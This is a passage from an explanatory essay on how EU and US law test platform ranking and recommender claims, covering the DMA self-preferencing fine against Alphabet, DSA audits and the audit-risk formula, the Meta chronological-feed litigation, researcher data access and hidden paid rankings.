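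### A ban on self-preferencing

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers from favouring their own services over similar ones and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. To enforce this, the Commission doesn't have to define a market, prove dominance or show any effect on competition.

The Act also has no general efficiency defence. A gatekeeper can't excuse favouring its own service by showing that users benefit, though it can argue that it applied the same conditions to everyone.

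On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had broken this rule, and fined it €460 million. *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists eight kinds of favoured service: comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. It describes the results page for transaction queries and for content queries, and applies the law to each.

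Much of the unequal treatment was visible on Google's results pages. According to IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026), Google put its own services at the top or gave them enhanced pictures and filters, while similar services from others were less prominent. The Commission could document this difference by looking at the pages, without estimating how relevant each service was.

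Google's page is therefore an easier case than Amazon's rankings. A hidden bonus in a ranking score isn't visible on the page, so a regulator would need the platform's ranking data or one of the tests for bias. The regulator would also have to decide what makes two products "similar".

Gatekeepers can also argue that there is no separate service to favour. A box of flight times could be seen as Google's own flight service or as a good way of answering a search. The Commission treated the boxes as distinct services, so Google could not defend them simply as features of its search engine.

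The Act also requires companies to demonstrate compliance. Alphabet had to submit a report on the day its obligations began, 7 March 2024, and the Commission examined whether the measures it described were sufficient. The Commission opened proceedings 18 days later and reached its decision after 28 months. The Google Shopping case lasted from 2010 to 2017, and the appeals took another seven years.

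The new decision may also end up in court. Google said it was considering an appeal, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that "Regulation should improve products, not make them worse" (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*). The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. Google had already started testing changes to how it presented shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission called substantial progress. The Commission and Google were still discussing how the decision would apply to Google's AI-written answers.

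### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Large accountancy firms carried out most of the first audits, which came out in late 2024.

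For each duty, the auditor's conclusion about the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the auditor must reach these conclusions with "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. The regulation sets no probability for it. Accountants distinguish it from limited assurance, under which auditors say only that they found nothing suspicious. Reporting that a test has not rejected a candidate objective is closer to limited assurance.

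The regulation tells auditors to consider three risks. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform fails to comply in the first place, control risk the risk that its own checks miss the failure, and detection risk the risk that the auditor misses it too. Accounting textbooks multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a platform's description of its recommender is wrong, a 50% chance that its internal checks miss the error and a 30% chance that the auditor misses it too. The audit risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3%. The 30% is the detection risk, which equals 1 minus the power of the auditor's tests, so the tests have 70% power.

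Under the formula, an audit can also appear to provide high assurance with very little testing. If the auditor believes that the platform's internal checks miss only 10% of errors, the audit risk is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, even if the auditor never tests the recommender. Accounting standards therefore require some direct testing, however good the internal checks seem. The EU regulation also provides for tests of algorithmic systems. Still, an audit that consists mainly of interviews and document reviews relies heavily on what the company says about itself.

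An auditor can test a disclosure by comparing it with design documents and code, then changing one input at a time to see how much the recommendations change. The comparison can confirm that the recommender uses the listed criteria, but it can't show that they matter most. Suppose a platform says that it ranks mainly by a user's interests and a post's age. The auditor could hold both constant, vary the predicted number of replies and measure the change in ranking. If predicted replies affect the ranking more than age does, the disclosure is incomplete.

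The result may depend on how the auditor measures importance, as it did for the two experts in the Trivago case. The Act does not prescribe a measure for "most significant", so the auditor should state one beforehand.

The disclosure rule covers parameters, so a platform can comply without having its objective tested. If it discloses that it ranks its feed by predicted replies, it complies even if users would prefer something else. A negative audit opinion doesn't establish a violation. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and explain why it rejects any of them, but the Commission decides whether to take action.

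### A test that anyone can repeat

The Act's more specific duties are easier to test. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta offered a chronological feed, but it wasn't prominent, and the app returned to the profiled feed after the user closed it.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible and to preserve the user's choice, as DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) reports. The order came in preliminary proceedings, which provide a quick remedy but do not finally settle the dispute. Meta appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued its judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026),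 on 10 March 2026. The court ruled for Bits of Freedom, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026).

Anyone can check whether the app keeps a setting by choosing the chronological feed, then closing and reopening the app. A Bobby audit needs this kind of yes-or-no condition. The result doesn't depend on why Meta resets the feed or on whether the profiled feed maximizes engagement or satisfaction.

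The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, also involved a discrepancy that outsiders could observe. X marked accounts as "verified", but anyone could buy the mark without X meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission found the design deceptive. The fine also covered shortcomings in X's public ad archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data.

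### What researchers can ask for

Under the Act, researchers can request publicly accessible data from the largest platforms, and since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data. A national authority first checks whether the researchers are independent, can keep the data secure and need it. A platform can ask the authority to change the request if disclosure would create serious security risks or expose trade secrets.

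Under the rules, researchers may request data such as what individual users saw, the data behind personalized recommendations and the results of a platform's own experiments. Records of what users saw would avoid the problem of unrealistic test accounts. Experimental results would be even more useful for comparing candidate objectives, because they come from interventions on real traffic.

But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, elections or public health. A study of discriminatory job ads would easily qualify. Researchers studying whether a shop favours its own brands would have to argue that this concerns consumer protection, which the Act includes among those rights, and the authority might disagree.

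### When contradicting a claim is enough

Consumer law comes closest to treating a rejected claim as a violation in itself. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, settled an FTC case for $350,000. It had told consumers that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payment, but according to the FTC it sold higher positions. Under US law, a misleading claim can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to deceive, as long as the claim was likely to affect consumers' choices. The FTC had to show much more to challenge Google, because Google's alleged offence was excluding competitors rather than misdescribing its rankings.

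EU law goes further for paid rankings. It bans search results that don't clearly disclose that a seller paid specifically for a higher position, and the regulator doesn't have to show that this misled anyone. A higher commission on each sale can count as such a payment, according to the law's explanatory text, but ordinary listing fees don't.

On the invented booking site, hotel B rose to the top after its fee went up. The site would violate the EU ban if it had offered hotels higher positions in return for higher fees without telling users. A competition authority would also have to show that the site was dominant and that the practice could harm competition. An equality body would have a case only if the ranking disadvantaged a protected group.

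The site could comply with the ban on hidden payments by clearly labelling hotel B's position as paid. It could keep ranking hotels the same way, but it could no longer honestly claim to rank them by relevance alone.
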